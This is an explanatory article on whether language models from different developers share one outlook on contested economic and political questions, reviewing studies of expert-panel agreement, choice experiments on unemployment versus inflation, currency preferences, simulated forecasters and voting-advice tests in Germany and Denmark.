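# Do language models give the same answers to contested political and economic questions?

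## What it means for models to agree on a contested question

A large language model is a program that produces text, and the best-known ones run chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People ask these assistants about taxes, immigration and elections. Assistants from competing companies often give similar answers, even to contested questions, which are questions that informed people answer differently because they disagree about facts, forecasts or values. This similarity is called viewpoint homogeneity, whatever political direction the answers take. Researchers dispute how much of it there is and what produces it. The dispute matters in practice because someone who consults three assistants to get different opinions may get the same opinion from all three.

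### Unemployment against inflation

Central banks raise interest rates to slow the rise in prices, but higher rates tend to increase unemployment. Should a central bank accept higher unemployment to bring inflation down faster? American policymakers were split on a similar question in October 2026, when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, held its rate at 3.75 to 4 percent. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, said that inflation had been above the 2 percent goal for close to six years while unemployment had changed little (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026) reports that two of his colleagues voted against the decision because they wanted a rise. Former Fed officials and staff had also been divided in March, when Duke University (2026) asked them what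 policy would suit the year. Thirteen said no change, six said a rise and eight said a cut.

Part of the question is factual, namely how much output economies have lost in past attempts to lower inflation. In *Tradeoffs and Sacrifice over Rate Cycles*, Forbes, Ha and Kose (2025) examined the interest-rate cycles of 24 advanced economies from 1970 to 2024 and computed sacrifice ratios, the output an economy loses for each percentage point by which inflation falls. After the pandemic, the median loss was 0.4 percent of a year's GDP and the median fall in inflation was 8.5 points, a very small loss for such a fall by historical standards. But the sacrifice ratio leaves out the price level, and prices rose over 4 points a year faster than they would have with inflation at 2 percent. Two people can accept all these numbers and still disagree about whether the episode went well.

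A governor voting on rates also has to predict what a rise will do this time, and experts disagree about this even when they have the same information. Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy*, asked economists and American households to suppose that the Fed raised its rate by half a percentage point without changing its assessment of the economy. Among the experts, 72 percent expected unemployment to rise and 15 percent expected it to fall. Most experts also predicted lower inflation, while 57 percent of households predicted higher inflation. Households were more likely than experts to think of firms passing their borrowing costs on to customers.

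The remaining question is a value judgement about how much unemployment to accept, and for how long, in order to lower inflation by one percentage point. Forbes and colleagues say the answer depends on each central bank's situation and priorities. Under the Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026), the rate-setting committee follows a "balanced approach" when its employment and inflation goals conflict. The committee considers how far employment and inflation are from their goals and how long each might take to return, but the statement doesn't specify numerical weights for balancing them.

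A "yes" from a language model combines forecasts and value judgments. One model might answer yes with an explanation that forecasts few job losses, and another with an explanation that treats inflation as worse than job losses. The two answers would count as agreement, even though the explanations express views of the economy that have little in common.

### Who disagrees with whom

Some questions divide the public while economists are nearly unanimous. Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, put 19 policy statements to a panel of 41 academic economists and, in slightly simpler words, to samples of about 1,000 American households. The share agreeing with a statement differed between the groups by 35 percentage points on average, and the gap tended to be widest where the economists agreed most with one another. About 93 percent of the economists, but only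 23 percent of the public, thought a carbon tax was a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules for cars. Telling people that nearly all economists favored the tax raised the public's share only to 26 percent. Many respondents did not trust the government to return the revenue, while the economists had probably assumed, without saying so, that it would.

Other questions divide economists as well as the public, and a small change of wording can turn a question economists agree on into one that divides them. In the same survey, 92 percent of economists agreed that the 2009 US stimulus law had lowered unemployment, but only 53 percent agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs. The public responded to the two statements almost identically (46 and 43 percent agreed).

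The Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ* repeated the exercise with ten newer statements and a small public sample of 100. Among those who gave an opinion, 7 percent of economists and 80 percent of the public wanted a law against excessive prices during market shocks. The economists split 54 to 46 on a windfall tax on oil companies. Fewer than half of them had an opinion on whether artificial intelligence will substantially raise income growth, but 96 percent of those who did agreed that it will. Whether a question counts as contested among experts therefore depends partly on how the analyst treats "uncertain" answers.

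If ten models all favor the carbon tax, the near-consensus among economists is enough to explain their agreement, though much of the public would call the answer slanted. Economists split almost evenly on the windfall tax, so if all ten models favor it, their agreement must have another explanation.

### How a model arrives at an answer

Developers build a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest, the model processes a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Each wrong prediction slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Given a question about interest rates, it may continue with an exam answer, a newspaper column or an argument in a comment thread, since all of these follow such questions online.

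Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers, then have people or other models pick the better of two answers, and adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Political content can enter during pretraining, through the mix of arguments in the text, or during post-training, through what the judges reward, which may include caution and hedging as well as opinions. The finished assistant's default answer is the one it produces when nobody has asked for a role, a viewpoint or a list of alternatives.

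A model can give different answers to the same question. It gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The probability of a token with score *z* is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Suppose "agree" scores one point higher than "disagree" and every other token has a negligible probability. The model then answers "agree" 73 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 88 percent of the time at 0.5. At temperature 0 it always answers "agree", because the software takes the token with the top score.

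That setting can change how much agreement a study finds. Two models with exactly these scores give the same answer every time at temperature 0. At temperature 1 they match only when both draw "agree" or both draw "disagree", which happens with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61 percent. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) put economists' poll questions to 15 models at temperature 0, while *Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) used temperature 1 and repeated every scenario 100 times. The first procedure records each model's most likely answer but not how much more likely it was than the alternatives.

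### Agreement, slant and stability

Pairwise agreement is the usual measure of whether models give the same answers. It is the share of questions on which two models choose the same answer, averaged over all pairs when there are more than two models. Agreement is separate from slant, the political direction in which answers lean. Measuring slant requires first labeling each answer as left or right.

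The table uses three invented models, Alder, Birch and Cedar, to show how much the two can differ. L stands for the answer usually associated with the left ("no" for the first question) and R for the one associated with the right.

| Question | Alder, case 1 | Birch, case 1 | Cedar, case 1 | Alder, case 2 | Birch, case 2 | Cedar, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept more unemployment for faster disinflation? | L | L | L | R | L | L |
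| Raise the top income tax rate? | R | R | R | L | R | L |
| Freeze rents? | L | L | L | L | L | R |
| Raise the minimum wage? | R | R | R | L | L | L |

In case 1, every pair of models matches on all four questions, so pairwise agreement is 100 percent. But each model gives two left answers and two right ones, so the group has no slant. In case 2, each model gives three left answers out of four, a clear lean. All three models match on the minimum wage, but each pair matches on only one other question: Alder and Birch on rents, Alder and Cedar on income tax, and Birch and Cedar on unemployment. Pairwise agreement is therefore 50 percent, the same as expected if each model had chosen its answers by coin toss.

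Lean and agreement are only partly independent. The more strongly models lean the same way, the more they have to agree, and models that gave the left answer to every question would agree on every question. But models can all lean left overall and still differ on particular questions, and a high agreement figure does not show which way, if any, the models lean.

Both measures assume that a model's answer stays the same when the question is reworded. Suppose Cedar answers "no" to the unemployment question and also "no" when asked whether the central bank should tolerate inflation for longer to protect jobs. The two answers favor opposite policies, and a researcher who used only one wording would report a slant that came from the questionnaire. Stability is the degree to which one model gives the same answer across rewordings and repeated runs. Low stability usually reduces pairwise agreement,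 as random sampling does, but a habit that models share, such as saying yes to whatever the statement proposes, increases agreement even if the models have no common outlook. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), an experiment with pairs of Chilean policy proposals, found that the political pattern in the models' choices shifted with the prompt.

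### The instruments

The oldest instrument in this literature is the political compass test, an online questionnaire that scores respondents on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. It is quick, but it measures only slant. If the test weighted the four questions in case 2 equally, Alder, Birch and Cedar would get the same economic score despite disagreeing on half of the questions.

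Voting advice applications, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, match a voter's answers on policy statements to those of parties or candidates. Researchers enter a model's answers in place of a voter's. The parties usually supply their own positions, so researchers don't have to guess which answers count as left-wing, but the results apply only to one country and one election.

Expert panels give a benchmark of informed disagreement. The best known is run by the Clark Center at the University of Chicago, formerly the Initiative on Global Markets. Sapienza and Zingales used its economists. Panelists rate statements from strongly disagree to strongly agree, report their confidence and may add a comment. The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* explains that, since September 2022, "substantial" has described an effect large enough to matter and "measurable" one whose direction is clear. A person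 or model that overlooks these words answers a different question. One poll, which came close to the choice between jobs and prices, asked whether raising the Fed's inflation target from 2 to 3 percent would leave the long-run costs of inflation for households essentially unchanged. Larry Samuelson of Yale noted that over 50 years prices would rise 4.4-fold instead of 2.7-fold. Chad Syverson of Chicago thought that a move announced in advance, after inflation had returned to 2 percent, might have little effect. Christopher Udry of Northwestern wrote that he could not judge.

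In a choice experiment, respondents score or choose between concrete options instead of giving an opinion on a principle, and the researcher infers from many such answers how much each feature of the options mattered. Chupilkin told a model that it was a central bank governor voting on an interest-rate decision and listed seven projected outcomes, including inflation, unemployment and public debt. Each could be high or low, which gives 128 versions of the scenario. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, high unemployment lowered the score for the decision by about 17 points out of 100, and inflation of 5 percent instead of about 2 percent lowered it by about 13. Because the scenario supplies the forecasts, this method gets closer to the model's value judgement than any yes-or-no question does. The weights still depend on how far apart the researcher set the high and low values for each outcome, so these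 two figures don't show how the model weighs unemployment against inflation in general. Chupilkin also compared models from different developers only on a fiscal stimulus, not on the interest-rate decision.

Open-ended prompts are closest to ordinary use. The researcher asks the question as a user would, and human readers or another model classify the reply. Many assistants respond to the unemployment question with considerations on both sides, and a multiple-choice format forces them to give a verdict they would not otherwise have given. Free text avoids that, but the results then depend on the classifier's judgement. It is also unclear how to count agreement in free text, because a tally of yes and no answers misses the similarity between two assistants that give the same careful survey of the arguments.

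### The positions in dispute

Gürdal and Torul conclude that models from different developers largely share one outlook on economic policy, as does Chupilkin for a narrower set of models. Other researchers hold that answers differ by developer and by the language the user asks in. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that measurement can overstate agreement, because how far agreement exceeds what is expected depends on which models and questions are compared and on the null model, the analyst's description of how often independent respondents would agree.

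People who think the agreement is real have three competing explanations for it. It may come from pretraining, because developers use much of the same text, or from post-training, because they reward similar kinds of answers. Or it may come from the evidence, because on many questions the research supports one answer and any competent reader would reach it. This last explanation is more plausible for the carbon tax than for the question of how much unemployment is as bad as one point of inflation.

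## The case for one shared outlook: economic questions

The strongest evidence that models share an outlook on economics comes from the expert panel. Gürdal and Torul collected 885 statements that the panel's American, European and finance groups rated between November 2011 and January 2026, along with 45,983 ratings from 179 economists. They put every statement to 15 models, one older and two more recent from each of five developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

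The same prompt each time required the model to answer as an expert academic economist, pick one of five ratings from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", justify the choice in one or two sentences and report its confidence from 1 to 10. The study therefore measures opinions, which combine forecasts and values. Because the prompt assigns a role, these aren't the models' default answers. Two models that agree when imitating an economist may still give different advice to an ordinary user.

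### Agreement on the expert panel

Gürdal and Torul measured how often two models, or two economists, gave a statement exactly the same rating. They compared all 105 pairs of the 15 models and the 3,419 pairs of economists who had rated at least 100 of the same statements. They also sorted the statements into thirds by how widely the economists' ratings varied.

| Statements | Pairs of models, same rating | Pairs of economists, same rating |
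|---|---|---|
| All | 69.4% | 39.1% |
| Least disputed third | 79.6% | 46.5% |
| Most disputed third | 61.0% | 31.2% |

The split into thirds shows that models agree more often than economists even on the statements that divide economists, so easy answers can't be the whole explanation. On those statements, models go from agreeing 1.7 times as often as economists to agreeing twice as often. Gürdal and Torul describe this as a widening gap, though in percentage points it shrinks slightly, from 33 to a still large 30.

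Agreement hardly depended on who built the models. Two models from the same developer matched on 70.8 percent of statements, and two from different developers matched on 69.2 percent. If each company had given its models its own economic outlook, the first figure should be well above the second. But the same-developer figure comes from only 15 pairs, and successive models from one company can differ a lot. For example, Grok 4 chose the economists' most common rating on 59 percent of statements, and its successor Grok 4.1 did so on 45 percent.

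Part of the gap between models and economists comes from how they use the scale. Economists chose "strongly agree" 13.1 percent of the time and models 0.1 percent. Of the five developers' flagship models, only Gemini 3.1 Pro ever chose it, for 1.4 percent of statements. Two economists who both favor a carbon tax count as disagreeing if one chooses "agree" and the other "strongly agree", but two models almost never split this way. Models also chose "agree" about 60 percent of the time, which makes them more likely to match by chance. When Gürdal and Torul counted ratings one step apart as a match, a statistically significant gap remained.

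The average also hides some large differences in how often the models chose each answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "uncertain" to about a third of the statements and Grok 4.1 to fewer than 1 percent. Grok 4.1 chose "disagree" 44 percent of the time, nearly three times as often as GPT-5.2, so those two models gave different answers to a fair number of statements.

### Closer to the middle than most economists

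The models' answers cluster around the economists' most common answer. Grok 4.1 chose the economists' most frequent rating least often, on 45.2 percent of statements, and Gemini 3.0 Flash chose it most often, on 64.6 percent. The average economist on the panel chose it 52.4 percent of the time, less often than 13 of the 15 models. Models that all stay close to the economists' most common answer will also be close to one another, whether or not they have anything else in common.

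The models were less likely to match economists who reported high confidence. Gürdal and Torul think this is because the most confident panelists often hold minority positions. The models also matched American panelists somewhat more often than European ones, by 3.2 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The models' ratings were further from the economists' most common rating on statements that economists disputed. Gürdal and Torul found that the match was worse for statements published after 2019. They regressed the average distance between the models' ratings and the economists' most common rating on the year of the poll, the spread of the economists' ratings and the share of economists who were uncertain. When they included the last two variables, which measure dispute, the effect of the year fell by about 74 percent and was no longer statistically significant. So the newer statements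 were harder to match mainly because economists were more divided over them.

Gürdal and Torul go too far in calling this a failure of the models on contested questions. If 40 percent of economists choose "agree" and the rest are split among the other answers, a model that answers "uncertain" hasn't made a mistake. They concede that their measure treats the most popular answer as the correct one. The pattern does suggest that the models' shared answer isn't always the one economists favor. In some of the most disputed groups of topics, models chose the economists' most common rating less than 40 percent of the time, yet on the most disputed third of statements they matched one another 61 percent of the time. This comparison is rough because the two groupings don't coincide exactly.

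All 15 models did worse on questions of value than on questions of fact. The gap between the 134 statements containing words such as "should" and the other 751 ranged from 2.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku to 15.6 for Grok 3.

### Memory of past polls

The Clark Center publishes its polls, so models may have been trained on the results. A model that had memorized them would do well on old statements and suddenly worse on those published after its training cutoff, the date its training text ends. Gürdal and Torul tested for this sudden change in two older models that had enough polls after their cutoffs. For each model, they fitted one line to the errors in the 18 months before the cutoff and another to the errors in the 18 months after, then measured the jump between the lines.

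Gemini 1.5 Pro's error jumped by 0.213 of a step on the five-step scale (p = 0.028), as the memory explanation predicts. Claude 3 Haiku's error did not change detectably (−0.053, p = 0.664). Gürdal and Torul take this difference as a sign that developers' choices affect how much a model relies on remembered material, but they note that failing to find a jump doesn't prove there was none.

Even the contrast between the two models is uncertain. The reported p-values imply standard errors of roughly 0.10 and 0.12. If the estimates are independent, the difference between them is about 0.27 with a standard error near 0.16, which is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The design also assumes that nothing else about the polls changed at the cutoff.

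Pairs of models gave the same rating to 72 percent of the poll statements from 2011 to 2018 and to 66 percent of those from 2024 to 2026, so their agreement was not limited to old polls. Some of the newer polls may still be in the training text of the most recent models.

### Freshwater votes, saltwater reasons

American economists call two schools of thought "freshwater" and "saltwater". Freshwater economists, whose traditional home is Chicago on the Great Lakes, tend to trust markets. Saltwater economists, at coastal universities such as Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, are more open to government intervention. Gürdal and Torul count the Hoover Institution as freshwater although it is in California, because the label refers to the school of thought.

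They tested whether a model was more likely to match the rating of a panelist from one school than the ratings of other panelists on the same statement. Thirteen of the 15 models matched freshwater economists significantly more often than they matched economists outside both groups. They tended to match saltwater economists more often too. The freshwater advantage was larger than the saltwater one for ten models, but usually not by much. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the advantage was 3.8 percentage points for freshwater economists and 1.9 for saltwater economists. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.6 and 1.3, a difference smaller than the standard error of either number. GPT-5.2 showed no tilt.

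The written justifications suggested the opposite. Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write five sample justifications for each statement, one for each rating. They converted these and the models' own justifications into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. They then turned each justification's similarity to the five samples into weights on the five ratings, using the same formula that turns token scores into probabilities, with a temperature of 0.01. At that temperature, a sample that is only 0.01 more similar than another gets 2.7 times its weight. By this measure, "strongly agree" received 22.3 percent of the weight, although the models almost never chose that rating.

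To help place the justifications between the schools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitated three economists, Daron Acemoglu of MIT, Emmanuel Saez of Berkeley and John Cochrane of Hoover. Ten models were closest to the imitated Acemoglu, four to the imitated Saez and only Grok 4.1 to the imitated Cochrane. On 346 statements where the imitated Acemoglu and Cochrane were at least two steps apart, 14 of the 15 models leaned towards the imitated Acemoglu.

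The votes and the reasons appear to lean in opposite directions, but the two results use different benchmarks. The votes are compared with ratings by real panelists, and the reasons with one model's imitations of Acemoglu, Saez and Cochrane. The average distances to those three were 1.10, 1.12 and 1.16, which differ little. The ratings recovered from the justifications also track the panelists worse than the plain votes do, matching the panel's most common rating 28 to 38 percent of the time. This could be because the method recovers a model's real view when its vote is cautious, or because the method is noisy. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was judged using samples it had written.

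The models' justifications complicate the idea of a single outlook. All the models gave similar reasons on older statements, but on the newest ones their reasoning separated into distinct clusters, even though their votes still matched about two thirds of the time. If this holds up under a better measure, models from different companies reach the same verdict by different arguments.

The remaining limits concern the setup. Gürdal and Torul used only one prompt, so they could not check whether a different wording would change the answers. They also set the temperature to 0, which leaves out the variation that users normally encounter. Most of the models answered without the extended reasoning that many now offer, except for two DeepSeek models that reason at length by default.

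### What models give up for lower unemployment

Chupilkin's choice experiment gives the model the forecasts, so it measures the model's preferences. The interest-rate decision was one of five scenarios in the original version of July 2025. In the other four, the model played a minister deciding on a fiscal stimulus, a trade liberalization, a tax reform or a regulatory reform. Every scenario included the same seven two-year projections. For example, public debt would either reach 90 percent of GDP or stay below 60 percent, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality, would rise or fall by two points. The model replied with a number from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt). GPT-4o mini gave 64,000 answers across the five scenarios.

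Chupilkin estimated the weights with a linear regression:

score = *a* + *b*₁ × growth + *b*₂ × inequality + … + *b*₇ × bank risk + error

Each outcome is coded as 1 if it is high and 0 if it is low. Every combination occurs equally often, so the weight *b* on an outcome is the average score when it is high minus the average score when it is low. GPT-4o mini gave policies an average score of 69 when unemployment was low and 53 when it was high, so the weight on unemployment is about −16. The sum of these weights accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation in the model's scores.

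Across the five scenarios, environmental harm and inequality each lowered the score by about 14 points, a higher risk of bank failures by 13, high debt by 9 and high inflation by 7. Faster growth raised it by only 3. Chupilkin describes this pattern as left of center because unemployment and inequality counted for more than debt and inflation.

In the monetary-policy scenario, high inflation had more than twice the weight it had in any of the other four, so the model's weights did vary with its assigned job. Bank risk became the largest weight, at 18 points, just ahead of unemployment. But environmental harm (16 points) and inequality (14) still outweighed inflation (13), which is odd for a central banker, whose mandate normally starts with prices.

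Chupilkin ran the fiscal-stimulus scenario on four more models. The table shows how much the score changes when each outcome is high instead of low. The last column is the weight on unemployment divided by the weight on inflation.

| Model | Unemployment | Inequality | Public debt | Inflation | Unemployment ÷ inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −17.5 | −12.5 | −9.0 | −5.9 | 3.0 |
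| GPT-4o | −36.1 | −16.3 | −17.7 | −6.9 | 5.2 |
| Claude Haiku | −12.1 | −9.2 | −6.8 | −1.7 | 7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | −41.7 | −9.9 | −5.8 | −2.4 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −22.6 | −17.4 | −12.4 | −11.9 | 1.9 |

All five models gave unemployment the most weight and, of the four outcomes shown here, inflation the least. Chupilkin calls the results "remarkably consistent", which is fair for the order of priorities, but the models differ in how much weight they give one outcome relative to another. Gemini gives high unemployment about twice as much weight as high inflation, while Claude Sonnet gives it 17 times as much. Sonnet's ratio is imprecise because its weight on inflation is not clearly different from zero. But even at the upper end of the margin of error, that weight would be about 5.5 points and the ratio nearly 8, four times Gemini's.

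How much unemployment to accept for lower inflation depends on this ratio, which differed between models. The differences did not follow company lines, since the largest and smallest weights on unemployment both came from Anthropic models.

Chupilkin's December 2025 revision changed one of the main findings. In the July version, growth was the least important outcome in most scenarios. In the revised abstract, Chupilkin lists high growth, low unemployment and low inequality as the outcomes most models strongly prefer over low inflation and low debt. In July, even "low" growth was half a percentage point above the baseline forecast, so both options were improvements on it, which may be why growth affected the models' choices so little. The preference for jobs and equality over low inflation and debt remained in the revision, including in monetary-policy settings.

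The experiment had no human respondents. Voters or finance ministers might also give unemployment the largest weight if they saw the same seven projections. The results show that five models rank the outcomes similarly, but they don't show that this ranking is further left than anyone else's.

### Which money an AI agent would hold

In March 2026 the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a Washington nonprofit, reported that none of 36 models from six developers preferred state-issued money when asked to choose a currency for themselves (*Study*, 2026). The institute, which studies Bitcoin policy, has an obvious interest in the result. In its release, it advises policymakers to prepare for AI agents that favor "open, permissionless systems". David Zell, its founder and one of the study's four authors, previously led education and advocacy at BTC Inc, a Bitcoin company.

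The test, like Chupilkin's, concerns preferences. According to the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Methodology*, each model played an autonomous AI agent in 28 open-ended scenarios about saving, paying, pricing and settling debts. The researchers ran every scenario at three temperatures and with three random seeds, which gave 252 answers per model and 9,072 in total. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sorted the answers into categories.

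The institute's *Which money do AI agents prefer?* reports that 48.3 percent of answers chose Bitcoin, 33.2 percent chose stablecoins, and 8.9 percent chose state currency or bank money. Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The institute groups them with Bitcoin as "digitally-native" money and concludes that over 90 percent of answers rejected traditional currency. But a dollar stablecoin still depends on the dollar for its value, even though it isn't held in a bank account. Grouping stablecoins with state currency and bank money instead gives a total of about 42 percent, not far below Bitcoin's share.

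The instructions also favored Bitcoin without naming it. They told each model that it had no loyalty to any currency or financial institution, and listed properties that should guide its choice. These included "censorship resistance" and "counterparty risk" (the risk that the other party fails to pay), which Bitcoin's supporters emphasize most. One saving scenario required a store of value not tied to any country's monetary policy or banking system, which rules out state money. The Bitcoin Policy Institute acknowledges that the framing may have influenced the results and says it plans to test other framings.

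Models from different developers varied widely within this supposed consensus. Anthropic's models chose Bitcoin 68 percent of the time on average, DeepSeek's 52, Google's 43, xAI's 39 and OpenAI's 26. Individual models ranged from 91.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 18.3 percent for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 chose stablecoins 38.9 percent of the time and state money 37.7 percent, so the claim that no model preferred state money holds for GPT-5.2 by about one percentage point.

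The Bitcoin Policy Institute's figures include gaps wider than the 42 points between Anthropic and OpenAI, which the institute describes as the widest gap produced by any variable in the study. Bitcoin's share was 79 percent in the saving scenarios and 31 percent in the settlement scenarios, and among Anthropic's models it rose from 41 percent for Claude 3 Haiku to 91 percent for Opus 4.5. Temperature made almost no difference.

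Despite these objections, the models agree on some points. The institute reports that models from all six developers preferred Bitcoin as a long-term store of value, and that stablecoins led for everyday payments. It is unknown how much of this agreement would remain under neutral instructions. The study is weak evidence for a shared economic outlook, and the differences between developers are at least as striking as the similarities.

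### The spread of simulated forecasts

Economists have also begun to use models in place of survey respondents, asking one model to play hundreds of households or executives. These studies measure expectations about the economy, and most of them test a single model. They show how much one model's answers vary when the prompt asks it to be different people, but they can't show whether rival developers' models agree.

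It often produces very little. Others have found this too, but *Prompting for Policy* reports the most extreme result.

In *Prompting for Policy* (2025), a panel of artificial forecasters with varied personal descriptions predicted unemployment and other economic variables. The middle half of their forecasts usually fell within a range of less than 0.001 percentage points. Among human forecasters, that range was 0.17 points for current-year unemployment and somewhat larger at longer horizons. The artificial panel's forecasts were still often about as accurate as the human ones. In *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents*, Lin, Sun and Yan (2025) gave simulated respondents more elaborate components than a simple prompt, but their expectations were still more alike than those of real people.

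More information about each person helps. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officers of particular American companies. The real officers had rated their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100 in a quarterly survey between 2002 and 2025. For each of 6,075 responses, the model received a profile of the company and any earlier answers from that officer. It could also search the web but was told to ignore anything published after the survey date.

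Within a quarter, the standard deviation of the model's scores averaged 12.3 points, compared with 16.5 for the real officers, so on average the model reproduced about 75 percent of the human spread. The figure was 90 percent for officers with earlier answers on record, but only 26 percent for first-time respondents. Most of the variety came from the human answers in the prompt. A company's industry, size and location were not enough to make the model's executives differ from one another as much as real ones do.

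The simulated officers' scores also moved together more than those of the real officers. The model's average score had a standard deviation of 9.5 points from quarter to quarter, compared with 6.7 for the humans. One possible reason is that the model responds to economic news in much the same way whichever executive it is playing, though Graham and colleagues did not test this.

Raising the temperature is another way to get more varied answers. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Bank of England's survey of British households. They gave the model each respondent's age, income, housing and region, along with recent price rises for food, energy and other goods, and asked about past and future inflation. The table shows the standard deviation of the answers for February 2023, in percentage points.

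| Inflation rate asked about | Model, temperature 0 | Model, temperature 1.5 | Households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past 12 months | 3.8 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| One year ahead | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Two years ahead | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Five years ahead | 1.8 | 2.5 | 4.8 |

At temperature 1.5 the model's answers about past inflation varied as much as the households' did, but the added variation was noise. The correlation between a household's answer and that of its simulated counterpart was −0.01, so the model could not predict which households would give high answers. Its answers about future inflation were too similar at both temperatures. Older people perceived much higher inflation than the young, perhaps because they remembered earlier episodes, but the simulated respondents showed no such pattern. In the updated version, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026) add that the model lacks a consistent account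 of how individual prices make up inflation.

Successive models from one company can also disagree. When Anesti and colleagues asked several of OpenAI's GPT models about inflation without giving them the price information, the average answer was about 3 percentage points higher for each year later that a model was released. The increase appeared even among models with the same official training cutoff.

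Only one of these forecasting studies directly compares models from different developers, and their agreement was moderate. In *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash, a ChatGPT model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each simulated how far market participants would disagree about interest rates after European Central Bank press conferences. The intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when raters give identical scores, was 0.50 for three-month rates, 0.47 for two-year rates and 0.41 for ten-year rates. The three models' average tracked actual market volatility better than the individual models did. Averaging cancels random error, so this improvement alone doesn't show that the models had different views of the economy, although each may have captured information the others missed.

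## The case for one shared outlook: political questions

Models from different developers also tend to give answers on the same side of party politics. *The Politics of AI* (Rozado, 2024), a report for the British think tank Centre for Policy Studies, was an early broad test. It found that 23 of 24 models gave left-leaning answers in almost every category of question. The developers of the other model had designed it to be right of centre. Rozado's 2025 follow-up for the Manhattan Institute used several methods and also found a left lean in most chatbots, to varying degrees.

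These findings concern slant, so they are only indirect evidence that models share the same views. Later studies compare models' answers with those of parties, politicians and voters, and one also compares the models with one another.

### Voting advice questionnaires

Shortly before the German federal election of February 2025, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues put the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat to three models, five times each (*A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, 2025). The Wahl-O-Mat gives a party a full point when its answer matches the user's, half a point when only one of the two answers is neutral, and no points when the answers are opposed. Some statements can count double. The table shows each model's percentage agreement with seven parties.

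| Party | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 (distilled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party (left) | 80.7 | 77.5 | 70.2 |
| Greens (centre-left) | 79.6 | 84.8 | 73.6 |
| SPD (centre-left) | 75.3 | 86.3 | 68.1 |
| BSW (new party, split from the Left Party) | 65.1 | 67.5 | 56.8 |
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 47.5 | 45.2 | 49.4 |
| FDP (centre-right, libertarian) | 40.6 | 43.5 | 51.9 |
| AfD (right-wing) | 26.9 | 25.4 | 32.2 |

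GPT-4o comes from an American company and DeepSeek V3 from a Chinese one, yet both scored at least 75 percent with the Left Party, the Greens and the SPD, and about 26 percent with the AfD. The last column adds less evidence than it seems to, because this version of R1 is Meta's Llama model further trained on R1's output.

The figures for GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 aren't default answers. GPT-4o sometimes gave a verdict only after Dormuth and colleagues told it to behave like a human. DeepSeek V3 replied that it was neutral because it was an AI, until they gave it the role of a voter. Models with similar party scores can also disagree with each other. Two models that each match the Greens on 80 percent of yes-or-no statements could give different answers on as many as 40 percent of them.

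In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) put the same 38 statements to open models, which anyone can download. For each model, they gave the five parties in the new parliament imaginary seats in proportion to their agreement with it, then averaged the parties' positions, weighted by seats, on a line from the Left Party to the AfD. Every model came out left of centre. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) were on average 9 percent of the way from the centre to the left end, those with 32 billion were at 14 percent, and larger ones were at 22 percent. Applying the same formula to GPT-4o's scores in the table gives about 22 percent. If this pattern holds, large models should agree with one another more than small ones do, because they share a stronger lean.

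Exler and colleagues also conclude that a model's country of origin makes no difference. But they compared only one American and one Chinese model, whose scores differed by 1.8 points, and two models are too few to support that conclusion. Their finding of a left lean is better supported, since *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) and *GermanPartiesQA* (2024) had found similar tilts in earlier models.

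In February and March 2026, researchers in Denmark tested models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, on statements from the tests that candidates there answer before elections. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*, a summary of the study, reports that every model was at or to the left of the centre, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

The Danish team then asked chatbots to recommend parties to invented voters whose views came from real candidates' answers. The chatbots recommended three parties far too often: the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the economic right. Some chatbots never put the Conservatives or Venstre, the main centre-right party, first.

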